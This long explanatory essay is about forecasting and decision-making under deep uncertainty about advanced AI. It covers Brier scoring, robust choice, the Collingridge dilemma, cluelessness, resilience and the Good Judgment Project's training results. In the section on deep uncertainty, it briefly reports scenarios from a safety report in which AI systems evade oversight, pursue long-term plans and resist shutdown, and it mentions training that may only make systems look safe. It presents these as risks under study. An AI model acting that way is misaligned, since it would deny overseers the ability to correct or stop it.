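# Long-term thinking and decision-making under deep uncertainty about advanced AI

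## Deep uncertainty, forecasts and long horizons

Long-term thinking means considering effects years or decades away when making decisions. Governments and AI companies face many such decisions, including which systems to train, what safeguards to require before release, and how much work to hand over to machines when people can no longer check it line by line. *From Sycophancy to Sensemaking* (2026), a paper on how people and AI systems decide things together, describes why such decisions are difficult. The aims are in dispute, feedback comes late and mixed up with other causes, and mistakes are hard to reverse.

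Two research traditions are relevant to decisions like these. Psychologists and political scientists who study forecasting ask people for probabilities and later score them against what happened. Policy analysts, many of them at the American research institute RAND, study how to choose when nobody trusts the probabilities. Water agencies and climate planners were using the analysts' methods long before anyone applied them to AI.

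### Known odds, estimated odds and no agreed odds

The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty in 1921. With risk, "the distribution of the outcome in a group of instances is known", a phrase that the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries' *Redefining uncertainty in our unpredictable world* quotes from his book. For example, a company that sends a random 5% of its AI agent's actions to a human reviewer knows the chance that any given action will be reviewed, because it set that chance itself.

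Under ordinary uncertainty, nobody has set the odds, but the data allow a decent estimate. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares the forecasts of AI systems with those of people. In *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds drew a straight line through the scores of the leading language models and extended it until it met the score of superforecasters, people with a record of top accuracy in forecasting tournaments. The projected date was May 2027, with a 95% interval from April 2026 to May 2028. They note that the interval covers error in fitting the line, but not the possibility that progress stops following a line. When they put the same scores on a different scale, the projected date was March 2027.

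So an estimate of this kind rests on a model that people are willing to accept for the purpose. Without such a model, they face deep uncertainty, meaning that they do not know, or cannot agree on, how actions lead to outcomes or how likely the outcomes are. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* also includes disagreement about how to value the outcomes in the definition.

Whether people could lose control of advanced AI systems is a good example of deep uncertainty. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* describes scenarios in which AI systems evade oversight, carry out long-term plans and resist shutdown, and notes that experts' views on how likely these scenarios are vary widely. There is little empirical evidence about AI catastrophes, so experts rely on best guesses, as *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026)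 observes. They also disagree about the mechanism, such as whether better training would make a system safer or only better at looking safe, and about values, such as how much medical progress to give up for a given reduction in risk.

Not everyone accepts the boundary between the last two categories. CEVE 421/521's *Deep Uncertainty*, a set of university lecture notes, lists AI's long-term effect on society as a standard example of deep uncertainty. But it also states that probabilities from expert judgement do not really differ from "objective" ones, since both rest on assumptions. Climate researchers have argued about this for years. Some say the science does not support probabilities for future emissions, while others answer that if experts don't give probabilities, other people will make up worse ones.

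A numerical forecast does little to settle a deeply uncertain question, though anyone can produce one if pressed. 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* reports that superforecasters put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 1%, while experts put it at 6%. There is no agreed set of past cases that could reconcile the two estimates.

### What a long horizon does to a question

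On behalf of a grantmaking organisation, Muehlhauser (2019) investigated the track record of long-range forecasts, which he defines as those that look ten or more years ahead. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* mostly reports reasons why that record is hard to interpret.

Long-range forecasting methods are hard to evaluate, partly because the ideal study, which would compare them on many long-range questions, would take at least ten years to produce results. A weather forecaster learns of a mistake the next day and can adjust, but someone who forecasts the state of AI in 2040 has to wait until then to check the forecast, and by that time the method may be obsolete.

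Distant outcomes also depend on chains of earlier ones. One example is a prediction about wages after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most economically valuable work at or above human level. The prediction depends on whether AGI arrives, what it costs to run, who controls it, how governments respond and what people then choose to do. If each of these five steps has an 80% chance given the ones before, the whole chain has a chance of 0.8⁵, or about 33%. At 90% a step the chance is 59%, and at 70% it is 17%, so two people who differ modestly about each step can differ widely about the final outcome.

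Forecasts can also be hard to judge because their terms are unclear or the statistics needed to check them change. Muehlhauser cites a 1964 prediction that automation would have advanced by 2000 to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". The forecasters did not say whether a machine would count if it only did well on IQ tests, or if it beat people at chess, so nobody can mark them right or wrong. AGI forecasts have the same weakness today, since definitions vary and the forecast date depends on the definition. Even precise forecasts can be hard to check when statistics change. A 1967 forecast gave the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but one of the two sources that researchers later found counted from age 15, and the two disagreed substantially anyway.

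Long horizons also change how small probabilities look. Suppose some disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, and the chance stays the same whatever happened the year before. The chance of getting through one year is 0.99, and of getting through 25 years is 0.99²⁵, about 0.78. The chance of at least one disaster in that time is therefore

1 − 0.99²⁵ ≈ 0.22, or about 22%.

A danger that a politician could reasonably ignore until the next election is therefore serious over a career. The estimate is also sensitive to the yearly chance assumed. Over 25 years, the risk is 12% at half a percent a year and 40% at 2% a year. It is hard to learn from experience which rate is right, because even at 2% a year there is about an 82% chance that ten years will pass without the event. A constant yearly chance is also a doubtful assumption for AI, because the systems change so much from one year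 to the next.

### How to tell a good forecast from a bad one

A forecast, in the strict sense, gives the probability that a defined event will happen by a defined date. The usual measure of its accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probabilities and what happened.

Suppose someone gives a 75% chance that an AI company will release a certain model by the end of June, which leaves 25% for no release. The company releases it. The outcome that happened counts as 1 and the other as 0, so the score is

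(1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125.

With no release, the score would have been (0 − 0.75)² + (1 − 0.25)² = 1.125. Lower scores are better. Zero is perfect, 2 is the worst possible, and a forecast of 50% scores 0.5 whatever happens. Many researchers count only one of the two terms, which halves every figure, so scores from different studies are comparable only if they use the same version. Kučinskas and colleagues use the halved version and report 0.086 for superforecasters. A person would get about the same score by always giving a 71% chance to events that happened and 29% to events that did not.

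The score squares the gap between forecast and outcome so that forecasters do best by stating what they believe. A forecaster who believes 75% and says so can expect a score of 0.75 × 0.125 + 0.25 × 1.125 = 0.375. Claiming certainty would give an expected score of 0.75 × 0 + 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, which is worse because lower scores are better. For a true belief p and a stated probability f, the expected score is 2[p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f²], which is smallest exactly when f equals p. If the gap were not squared, the forecaster would do best by rounding 75% up to 100%.

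A forecaster is well calibrated if their stated probabilities match how often such events occur. For example, about 70% of the things they call 70% likely happen. A forecaster can be well calibrated and still useless. Muehlhauser's example is a person who gives 50% to heads on every toss of a fair coin. Measuring calibration also takes many resolved forecasts, so a single estimate of the chance of losing control of AI by 2050 can't show that the forecaster is well calibrated. At most, the forecaster has a good record on other questions.

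The Brier score does little to separate small probabilities, which is a problem for forecasts of catastrophe. If a catastrophe does not happen, a forecast of 1% scores 0.0002 and a forecast of 6% scores 0.0072. The difference is tiny next to the ordinary noise in a set of questions, yet a government might act very differently on a 6% danger than on a 1% one.

Good forecasters usually start from a base rate, which is how often an event has happened in comparable cases. To judge whether a company will ship a product on time, they first look at how often it has done so before. For the larger questions about AI, people cannot agree on which cases are comparable. Some might compare AGI to electricity, others to earlier AI breakthroughs that failed to arrive on schedule, and others might say it has no precedent. Muehlhauser notes that many of his organisation's forecasts lack a clear base rate,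 and that some concern events that have never occurred.

Superforecasters earned the name mostly on geopolitical questions that resolved within about a year. In the Good Judgment Project, the tournament that made them known, most forecasts looked one to six months ahead. Short tournaments cannot show whether their skill carries over to questions with much longer horizons.

### Predicting first, or looking for a choice that survives

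In most formal planning, analysts assemble the evidence into a best estimate of the future and then recommend the action that suits it. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) calls this "predict-then-act" and acknowledges that it works well when the predictions are accurate and uncontroversial. Otherwise, people either argue over the projections and do nothing, or settle on a plan that fails when the future turns out differently.

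Analysts can instead start from a plan, test it against many plausible futures, and look for the conditions under which it fails. They want a robust strategy, one that does acceptably well across many futures even if it is best in none.

In a hypothetical example, a government can spend its budget for overseeing AI over the next ten years in one of two ways. A specialist office built around today's products would be worth 10 points if AI progress is slow but nothing if it is fast, because its expertise would go out of date. A general testing team would be worth 7 points if progress is slow and 6 if it is fast.

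Someone who relies on prediction first needs p, the probability of slow progress. The office has an expected value of 10p and the team 7p + 6(1 − p), or 6 + p, so the office is better if p is above two-thirds. An adviser who puts p at 80% and a colleague who puts it at 50% will recommend different options and end up arguing about p. Someone looking for robustness sees that the team does tolerably in both futures, while the office fails in one. That person can also ask how sure of slow progress we would have to be to prefer the office. Two advisers who put p at 10% and 60% have very different forecasts, but they can agree on the team because both estimates are below two-thirds.

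If the aim is the highest expected value, choosing the team in this example is itself a bet that p is below two-thirds, as a believer in probabilities will object. But it is much easier to judge whether p is above or below a threshold than to estimate p itself. A more serious weakness is that somebody has to draw up the list of futures. Their choice builds in an unstated judgement about what is plausible, and the test leaves out any future that nobody thought of. Choosing the robust option also means giving something up, here 3 points if progress turns out slow.

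The same idea appears in AI strategy. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should prioritize measures that avoid strategic disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course progress takes.

### Three things that "long-term thinking" can mean

People use "long-term thinking" to mean at least three abilities: judging distant outcomes accurately, planning well without accurate forecasts, and caring enough about later effects to act on them. Someone can have one without the others. For example, a parent may care a great deal about 2050 but have no idea what to do about it.

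In *Longtermist Institutional Reform*, John and MacAskill similarly divide the reasons governments neglect the future into what politicians know, what they want, and the institutions they work in. Institutions such as elections, which reward visible benefits within two to five years, can prevent even well-informed and well-meaning officials from acting for the long term. Knowledge and motivation also affect each other. John and MacAskill consider it rational to give a distant benefit less weight because it is uncertain, and think better information would reduce that discount. Better forecasts do not reduce discounting that comes from sheer impatience.

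Accurate forecasting, planning and care for later effects each need different evidence. The Brier score measures the accuracy of forecasts. Planning has no comparably simple measure, because outcomes depend on luck as well as the quality of the plan. *From Sycophancy to Sensemaking* recommends judging a decision by the premises and standards behind it at the time. People show care for later effects by what they give up for them.

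Forecasting tournaments and the training that goes with them test accuracy. Scenario writing, robust choice, plans with triggers and crisis games are mostly attempts to plan well when accurate forecasts aren't possible. Exercises in which people speak for a later generation mainly target how much participants care about that generation. AI assistants might help with forecasts or plans. Success in one of these areas is weak evidence of success in the others. For example, a course that improves someone's forecasts for next spring may not make them more willing to pay for a safeguard that matters in 2060.

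## Why long-range judgement about AI is treated as a critical skill

People who want governments and AI companies to get better at long-range judgement usually argue that some decisions about AI are hard to reverse, and that someone has to make them before there is good evidence about their effects. They also argue that institutions learn more slowly than the technology changes, and that faster progress will leave less time to correct mistakes. If these claims are right, trial and error is a poor way to steer AI, and a lot depends on how well a fairly small number of people judge its effects in advance.

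80,000 Hours' *Improving decision making in key institutions*, a career guide for people who want to do a lot of good, rates work on high-stakes decision-making as possibly among the best ways to improve the long-term future. The main reason is that a few government agencies and companies have an outsized role in managing the largest risks, so even a small improvement in how they reason could have large effects. Better judgement also helps with dangers nobody has thought of yet, as MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) point out in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper on what might follow if AI took over much of the world's research.

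### Decisions that are hard to take back

Many AI decisions are easy to reverse, such as how a company's chatbot behaves, but some are not. Once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, it can't take back the copies others have downloaded.

MacAskill and Moorhouse give examples with higher stakes. If a small group used AI to seize control of a country, nobody could count on later, more capable AI to restore the balance of power, because the same group would control it. Rules can be almost as durable. The last significant international agreement on outer space has stood effectively unchanged for nearly 60 years, so rules that governments agree on for space or autonomous weapons in the next few years could still apply long after AI has changed what is possible in either area.

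People often can't tell when they make a decision whether it can be undone. Doing nothing can also be irreversible if it lets a chance pass.

### Acting before the evidence is in

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma in 1980. Early in a technology's life, people can still steer it but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. But "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow", he wrote, as quoted in Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018). *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, explains that control gets harder partly because people and institutions adjust to the technology, and because groups with an interest in its survival form around it. For example, a hospital that has rebuilt its record-keeping around one AI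 model will resist a rule that takes the model away.

The legal scholar Shen (2026), in *AI Law Competition and Collingridge Dilemma's Policy Dimension*, argues that AI makes the dilemma worse. Rapid development shortens the period in which AI is easy to control, and the opacity of the models delays the knowledge that would justify controlling it. AI also spreads across many sectors at once, so more people come to depend on it before anyone understands it well.

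The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a related "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. They may entrench ineffective or harmful measures if they act on limited evidence, or leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive evidence. Collingridge described how knowledge and control change over a technology's life, while the evidence dilemma concerns a decision at one moment in it.

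Regulators can easily err by adopting a rule that becomes outdated or by waiting for tests to reveal a problem. Some governance schemes decide which models need extra precautions by how much computing power was used to train them. Developers have since found ways to improve models by using more computing power when the model answers a question, which makes the training figure a less reliable guide to what a model can do. The usual tests can also miss a problem entirely. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which researchers trained language models to sound warm or empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their scores on standard benchmarks stayed about the same.

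A simple calculation shows what judgement contributes here. Suppose a safeguard costs 1 unit and reliably prevents a danger that would cost 20. The probability that the danger is real is p. Acting now costs 1 either way. If officials wait and the danger is real, there is an even chance that proof arrives in time for them to install the safeguard, and an even chance that it comes too late. Waiting then has an expected cost of

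p × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 20) = 10.5p.

Acting now has a lower expected cost than waiting if p, the probability of the danger, is above about 10%. If there is a 90% chance that proof would arrive in time, the expected cost of waiting falls to 2.9p and the threshold rises to about 34%. Officials therefore need to estimate how quickly evidence will arrive as well as how likely the danger is. The calculation also assumes that the safeguard works, which may be the most doubtful assumption early in a technology's life.

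*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a research plan from Google DeepMind, tries to deal with the dilemma by dividing up the risks. It holds that waiting for conclusive evidence isn't viable for severe harms, even though early precautions are more likely to backfire. But it puts off addressing some risks until there is more evidence about the capabilities behind them, a decision that relies on the expectation that researchers will foresee those risks before they materialise.

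In some cases, waiting for evidence would destroy the opportunity to act. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the United States and China agreeing to share power and benefits no matter which of them first builds AI far more capable than people. While neither knows which will be first, both may prefer a guaranteed 20% of the resources to a 20% chance of all of them, but once one country has built it, that country has little reason to sign.

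### Slow institutions and faster progress

Rich Girven, who works on AGI crisis games at RAND, asks whether human institutions can "learn faster than the technologies they build". He takes the idea from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In cybernetics, control depends on feedback. A thermostat that checked the temperature only once a day would let the room get too cold and then too hot. Similarly, a government can steer AI by trial and error only if it sees the effects of one decision before the technology changes.

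Legislators often learn about changes in AI too late to respond. The European Union's AI Act took over three years to pass and will be difficult to amend, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance*. Meanwhile, the best AI systems improve noticeably from month to month.

A slow law doesn't prove that every institution is slow, though. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks for their most capable models in 2025, and several governments have set up ways to report incidents. But Bengio and colleagues find little evidence about how well such measures work, and an institution can revise its documents quickly without learning much. Girven raises the question of learning speed but doesn't measure it, and the games are meant for practice and don't test the claim.

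MacAskill and Moorhouse think the gap will widen. They expect AI to compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade, and they illustrate this by imagining the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times faster. In that version, the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to respond to Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have taken a quite different and much riskier course.

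People and procedures don't speed up along with the technology. During the COVID-19 pandemic, a key US meeting on authorising a vaccine took place almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because the regulator must announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. If an institution needs three years to notice and correct a mistake, technology advances by three years in the meantime at the present pace, but by the equivalent of thirty at ten times that pace. In *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, written for 80,000 Hours, Qureshi (2025) similarly argues that decisions that used to play out over years may have to be made in months.

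The case for better forecasting rests partly on the tenfold figure, which is itself a long-range forecast. But the argument doesn't depend on that exact number, because a smaller speed-up in technology would have the same effect to a lesser degree if deliberation stayed at its old pace.

Even if all four claims are true, they support other responses besides improving judgement, such as slowing AI down, which MacAskill and Moorhouse also suggest, or preferring policies that are easy to undo. People who emphasise judgement can answer that governments need it for those options too, for example to tell when a slowdown would do more good than harm.

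### Is there time to train anyone?

If AGI is only a few years away, a training programme may come too late to make much difference. A student who starts a degree in technology policy today might not reach a position of influence in time.

This is a good objection to training students, but a weaker one to training people who already hold responsible posts. Similarly, 80,000 Hours says it would concentrate on helping mid-career professionals switch to the problem if it thought AI was about to transform the world, whereas a new generation could learn the field if there were decades left. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that people learn slowly compared with how fast things may change, which is a reason to begin early. If humans stay in charge, they will make very important decisions based on what they already know, and may not be able to catch up once events accelerate. Short timelines also favour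 short courses, if those courses work.

Some people would go further and leave the hard questions to AI systems, which may soon have better judgement than we do. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this for some problems. If AI is about to transform drug discovery, for instance, spending more today on searching for drugs by hand has limited value. By the same logic, AI forecasters could make years of human forecasting practice redundant.

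But they also argue that some problems will arise before AI can handle them, and that some opportunities to act will have passed by then. Qureshi warns that if society waits for good AI decision tools, it may get them only after AGI has arrived. Someone also has to choose which AI advice to follow. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that government officials could already listen to impartial experts, yet choose advisers largely for personal acquaintance, loyalty and shared ideology. Without some effort beforehand, they would probably treat AI advisers the same way.

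### Cluelessness about distant effects

The distant effects of our actions may be too unclear to guide us at all. The philosopher Hilary Greaves examined this worry in "Cluelessness" (2016) and distinguished a simple form of the problem from a complex one.

Helping a stranger across the road is an example of the simple form. It might delay a driver, change which children are born, and so alter the course of history. But we have no more reason to expect the change to be bad than good, so the unknown effects cancel out in expectation and we can help.

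In the complex form, there are good reasons on both sides and no agreed way to weigh them. 80,000 Hours gives a good example from AI, though it doesn't use Greaves's term. Researchers who work on the largest, most advanced models may learn how to align them with human values, but they may also help bring dangerous systems closer. Informed people disagree about whether this work raises or lowers the overall risk, and the reasons on each side aren't symmetrical, so we can't assume they cancel out and ignore the question.

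More skill may not help with complex cases. Suppose that the good and bad outcomes of a research programme would be equally large, and that an honest adviser can say only that the chance of a good outcome is between 35% and 60%. Careful study narrows the range to between 45% and 55%, but the adviser still can't say whether the programme is worth having.

In a 2020 talk on evidence and the long term, Greaves favoured looking for actions whose long-run effects are easier to predict, such as reducing the risk of human extinction. That helps if such actions exist. With AI, though, people disagree about whether particular attempts to reduce the risk would increase it instead, so the effects of these attempts can also be hard to predict. Christian Tarsney, in "The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism" (2023), modelled how later events might cancel out the effects of what we do today. The case for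 acting for the very distant future survived in some versions of the model, but it could depend on tiny probabilities of enormous benefits, which many people are unwilling to act on.

Another answer is to stop trying to add up all the effects. In "Tough Enough?" (2022), Andreas Mogensen and David Thorstad examine whether it can be rational to choose a robust strategy under deep uncertainty, a question they take from RAND's work.

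The cluelessness objection, that nobody can tell whether an action's effects will be good or bad, is strongest against claims about the next million years. It is less obviously true of the many AI decisions that depend on what happens in the next five to thirty years. Someone who thinks the far future matters most can't dismiss it as easily, because an action with clear benefits by 2050 may still have unclear effects overall.

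### Resilience instead of foresight

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that governments should rely so heavily on anticipating AI's dangers. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), they treat AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity or the internet. They recommend resilience, the capacity of a system to withstand harm and adapt to it, as the main approach to catastrophic risk.

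In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) accepted much of Kapoor and Narayanan's economic argument, but thought AI's risks were abnormal because new dangers can emerge that even the developers did not expect. Kapoor and Narayanan replied with a second essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They point out that when the internet made new kinds of attack possible, companies paid people to report flaws, tested software automatically, and improved browsers, operating systems and the way they issued fixes. Nobody solved the problem by restricting access to computers. For biological attacks, they suggest better screening of orders for synthetic biological material and closer tracking of dangerous substances. Both would help whether or not an attacker had used AI, so a government could adopt them without predicting what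 AI will be able to do.

They also warn about acting on bad predictions. US officials once feared that encryption software would help criminals, so they imposed export controls, proposed giving the government a way to access private communications, and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer. Courts and later administrations rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

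Collingridge was sceptical of anticipating the effects of technology, although people often cite his dilemma as a reason to do so earlier. According to Genus and Stirling, he wanted decisions to be small, flexible and easy to correct, and he looked for technologies where people could discover mistakes quickly and fix them cheaply. Nuclear power and the space shuttle were among his examples of what to avoid, because both involved long lead times, large units, heavy investment and specialised infrastructure.

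He also showed how planners can become trapped by their own forecasts. Energy planners expected demand to grow, so they built more power stations to be safe. Consumers adjusted to the extra supply and used more, which made the forecast look correct and justified building again. Something similar could happen with data centres for AI.

Resilience still requires judgement. A government can't strengthen every hospital, school and power grid at once, so it has to decide which to protect first and find the money before an attack. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves want early warning systems, and in their original essay they make reducing uncertainty a major aim of policy. They concede that resilience requires governments to get better at ordinary policymaking, which the United States currently does badly. In their account, too many bodies can block a decision, and procedures have accumulated.

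Their disagreement with people like MacAskill and Moorhouse is partly about how many AI harms society could recover from. Society can repair a hacked hospital network, but it may not be able to reverse a loss of control over AI or over a government. Flexible policy can also come too late, as Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance* argues. If most harms are recoverable, resilience deserves most of the money. Deciding whether they are also takes long-range judgement, but cheap measures such as screening orders make sense either way.

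### When people know and do nothing

Governments and companies may also fail because they have no reason to act on what they know. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Skynet Isn't Sci-Fi* (2026) divides past failures to deal with new phenomena into failures of detection and failures of action. Climate change is mostly a failure of action. Qureshi notes that institutions ignored climate scientists for decades. More accurate forecasts might not have made much difference.

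AI companies have similar reasons to ignore good advice. A company that delays a model for extra testing may lose customers to a less cautious competitor, while other people bear much of the harm if the model turns out to be dangerous. A chief executive could therefore foresee the harm and still release the model. Bengio and colleagues describe the same competitive pressure between countries, which may hold back on safety measures if they think their rivals will not adopt them.

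The importance of this objection depends on how skill and incentives combine. For example, an agency that identifies the right course half the time, and then acts on it 20% of the time, gets things right for good reasons in 10% of cases. Training it to identify the right course 70% of the time would raise that total only to 14%, while doubling its willingness to act would raise it to 20%. But in an agency that acts on its conclusions 80% of the time, the same training would raise the total from 40% to 56%, a gain four times as large.

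It makes sense to train people where they are free to use what they learn, and to work on incentives elsewhere. 80,000 Hours comes close to this view. It finds it plausible that overcoming bureaucratic barriers matters more than inventing better techniques, and suggests that institutions will adopt a technique more readily if they can see that it serves their existing aims. A better forecast won't make someone give up a bad decision they have a strong interest in, but foresight can help to change incentives, since companies and governments may accept a shared rule more easily before they know which of them it will hurt.

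### What the argument needs from the evidence

80,000 Hours has doubts about whether the work can succeed. It calls the problem "moderately tractable", and reports that the people it has consulted disagree a lot about what to work on. Forecasting researchers have made most of their progress on well-defined questions about the near future. The organisation considers it unproven that people can reliably do much better than chance on broader questions, or on events more than a few years away. It also asks why competing businesses haven't already adopted better forecasting methods if they are so useful. Part of the reason may be that US law has often treated prediction markets, where people bet on future events, as illegal gambling. The methods may also be less useful than their supporters think.

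Training is worthwhile only if some people or methods are consistently better than others from one set of questions to the next. A single good result is weak evidence of this, because if 1,000 people answered ten yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, about one of them would get all ten right.

Judgement also has to improve with practice, tools or better procedures, and the improvement has to carry over to questions like those about AI. Most calibration training uses trivia questions. Intelligence agencies teach structured methods for challenging assumptions, but few researchers have tested whether these methods make people more accurate than a control group.

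Finally, better judgement has to change what institutions do. 80,000 Hours admits that little is known about this, especially in large organisations. Researchers could ask officials to record their decision before and after seeing a forecast. This would show whether the forecast influenced them, but not whether the second decision was better.

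## The Good Judgment Project: an hour of training in probability

The best-known experiment on teaching people to forecast took place during four tournaments between 2011 and 2015. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, sponsored the tournaments, in which five university-based teams competed to give the most accurate probabilities for world events. The Good Judgment Project, which psychologists at the University of Pennsylvania helped to lead, won by a wide margin each year. Its researchers also chose some of their forecasters at random to receive less than an hour of training, gave others none, and compared their scores.

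US intelligence agencies had reasons to pay for this research. In 2002 they stated with high confidence that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, but it had none. They also tended to avoid numbers. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) recall in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* that in 1961 the joint chiefs of staff thought a planned invasion of Cuba had about a 30% chance of success, but told President Kennedy it had "a fair chance", which he apparently took to mean better odds.

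### The forecasters and their questions

The project recruited volunteers through professional societies, research centres, alumni associations, science blogs and word of mouth. They needed a bachelor's degree and had to take about two hours of tests. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports that in the first two seasons, 83% were men, 76% were US citizens and almost two-thirds had some postgraduate education. Those who answered enough questions received $150 for the first season and $250 for the second, however accurate they were.

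Each season had between 100 and 150 questions, and forecasters chose which ones to answer. The questions included whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012 and whether North Korea would test a nuclear device within a given three months. In the first two seasons, questions stayed open for an average of 102 days, and the longest stayed open for 418. People could change their forecasts at any time, and the project averaged their Brier scores over the days a question was open.

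In the first season, the researchers randomly assigned 1,593 people to nine groups, which combined three training conditions with three ways of working. People took a module on probability, a module on building scenarios, or no module. Some worked alone, some worked alone but could see others' forecasts, and some worked in teams of up to 25 that talked on a website. Another 653 people traded in prediction markets. Most people who returned for later seasons kept their original training condition.

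### The ten items of CHAMPS KNOW

The training changed from year to year. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) describes a first version with five principles of probability. By the third season there were ten, whose initials spell CHAMPS KNOW. The first six are about forecasting in general and the last four are about politics.

C stands for comparison classes, the sets of similar past cases that give a base rate. Before the Iraq war, nobody preparing the US assessments seems to have looked for a base rate. About 4% of countries had nuclear weapons, 13% had some weapon of mass destruction, and in the Middle East the figure was 17%. An analyst who starts at 17% needs strong evidence to become nearly certain that Iraq had such weapons, although these figures don't show that it had none.

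H is for hunting for the right information, and A is for adjusting a forecast when news justifies it. M is for using mathematical and statistical models where they exist. P is for post-mortems, in which forecasters review a finished question to see what they got wrong. S originally stood for selecting questions where forecasters had an advantage. In the last season it became advice about how much effort to spend on each question, which is more useful to officials, who often can't choose their questions.

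K means knowing who holds power and what they want, and N means knowing the norms and procedures of institutions. In 2011, for example, headlines reported that most of the UN General Assembly favoured recognising a Palestinian state, but someone who knew UN procedure would also have known how easily a vote can be delayed. O means considering other perspectives, and W means allowing for wildcards such as accidents and shocks.

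### One question, worked as a trainee would

One tournament question, posed on 1 September 2011, was whether government forces would be involved in a deadly confrontation in the South or East China Sea by 31 December. The project's best forecasters used the starting figure below, but the later adjustments are invented to show the method.

A trainee first chooses a comparison class, such as earlier four-month periods in the same waters. About one in five of those periods included a deadly confrontation, so the forecast starts at 20%. The trainee then adjusts for the specifics of the current case. If fishing disputes are more common than usual that autumn, raising the forecast to 25% seems justified.

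A 25% chance of a confrontation over the whole period means a 75% chance of none. By 1 November, half the period has passed. If the danger is constant, the chance of no confrontation in the remaining half is √0.75, or about 87%. So if nothing has happened by then, the forecast should fall to about 13%, even without any news.

Suppose a patrol boat fires warning shots, and the trainee thinks such reports are twice as likely if a deadly confrontation is coming as if it isn't. A probability of 13% equals odds of about 0.15 to 1. The news doubles the odds to about 0.31 to 1, or 24%. If nothing else happens, the forecast falls again to about 9% by 11 December, when 21 days remain.

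On that day, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams got an average Brier score of 1.44, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone. Constant forecasts of 15% and 19% would give those scores. Lowering the forecast as the weeks passed was reasonable, but it worsened the trained teams' score. A single question is very weak evidence of whether a method works, so the researchers needed results from hundreds.

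### What an hour of training added

Chang and colleagues compared trained and untrained forecasters in each of the four seasons, counting only people who had answered more than 30 questions that year. Scores range from 0 (best) to 2 (worst).

| Season | Untrained people | Trained people | Untrained score | Trained score | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, probability module | 152 | 119 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10% |
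| 1, scenario module | 152 | 113 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 11% |
| 2 | 194 | 205 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% |
| 3 | 116 | 97 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% |
| 4 | 131 | 102 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% |

The abstract gives the range as 6 to 11%, though the figure for the second season is 12%. The difference was statistically significant every year. It was smallest in the last two seasons, after the module had grown to ten items, so the extra material didn't obviously help, but the questions and the mix of forecasters had also changed.

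Practice in an earlier season made no significant difference, but people who made more forecasts on each question tended to be more accurate. In the first and third seasons, this habit seemed to explain part of the benefit of training. In the third, trained people made 4.3 forecasts per question and untrained people made 1.9.

Forecasters with higher cognitive ability, as measured by tests of numeracy, pattern recognition and resistance to tempting wrong answers, also tended to be more accurate. On a scale that adjusts for the difficulty of each question, training improved scores by 0.08 to 0.16, depending on the season. Forecasters one standard deviation above average on all three tests scored about 0.06 to 0.09 better than those with average test results. After the first season, there was no sign that cleverer people gained more or less from the training than others. Together, all the factors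 the researchers measured, including training, explained only 10 to 20% of the differences between forecasters.

A 10% improvement is small for any one forecast. A forecaster who always assigned a probability of about 54% to the outcome that occurred would score 0.42, and one who assigned about 56% would score 0.38. The score depends on the square of the gap between forecast and outcome, so a 10% lower score means a gap about 5% smaller.

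The benefit could also come from avoiding a few bad mistakes. Mellers and colleagues found that when people said 100% early in a question's life, they were right only about 70% of the time. Such forecasts score an average of 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. If the same people had said 70%, they would have averaged 0.7 × 0.18 + 0.3 × 0.98 = 0.42. Making that correction on 22 of every 100 questions would lower an overall score from 0.42 to 0.38.

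Revising a forecast from 54% to 56% will rarely change what a government does unless it was already close to a threshold, but revising one from 100% to 70% might, because people who are certain see no reason to prepare for being wrong.

### Teams and superforecasters

Working in a team helped more than training did. For forecasts made in the middle of a question's life in the second season, people working alone scored 0.39 without training and 0.36 with it, while teams scored 0.32 without training and 0.28 with it. In the last week, teams scored 0.16 with or without the probability training. Team members shared news articles, argued about evidence and encouraged each other, and those who commented more were more accurate. The team result doesn't measure collaboration alone, though, because team members also received advice on how to criticise and explain forecasts.

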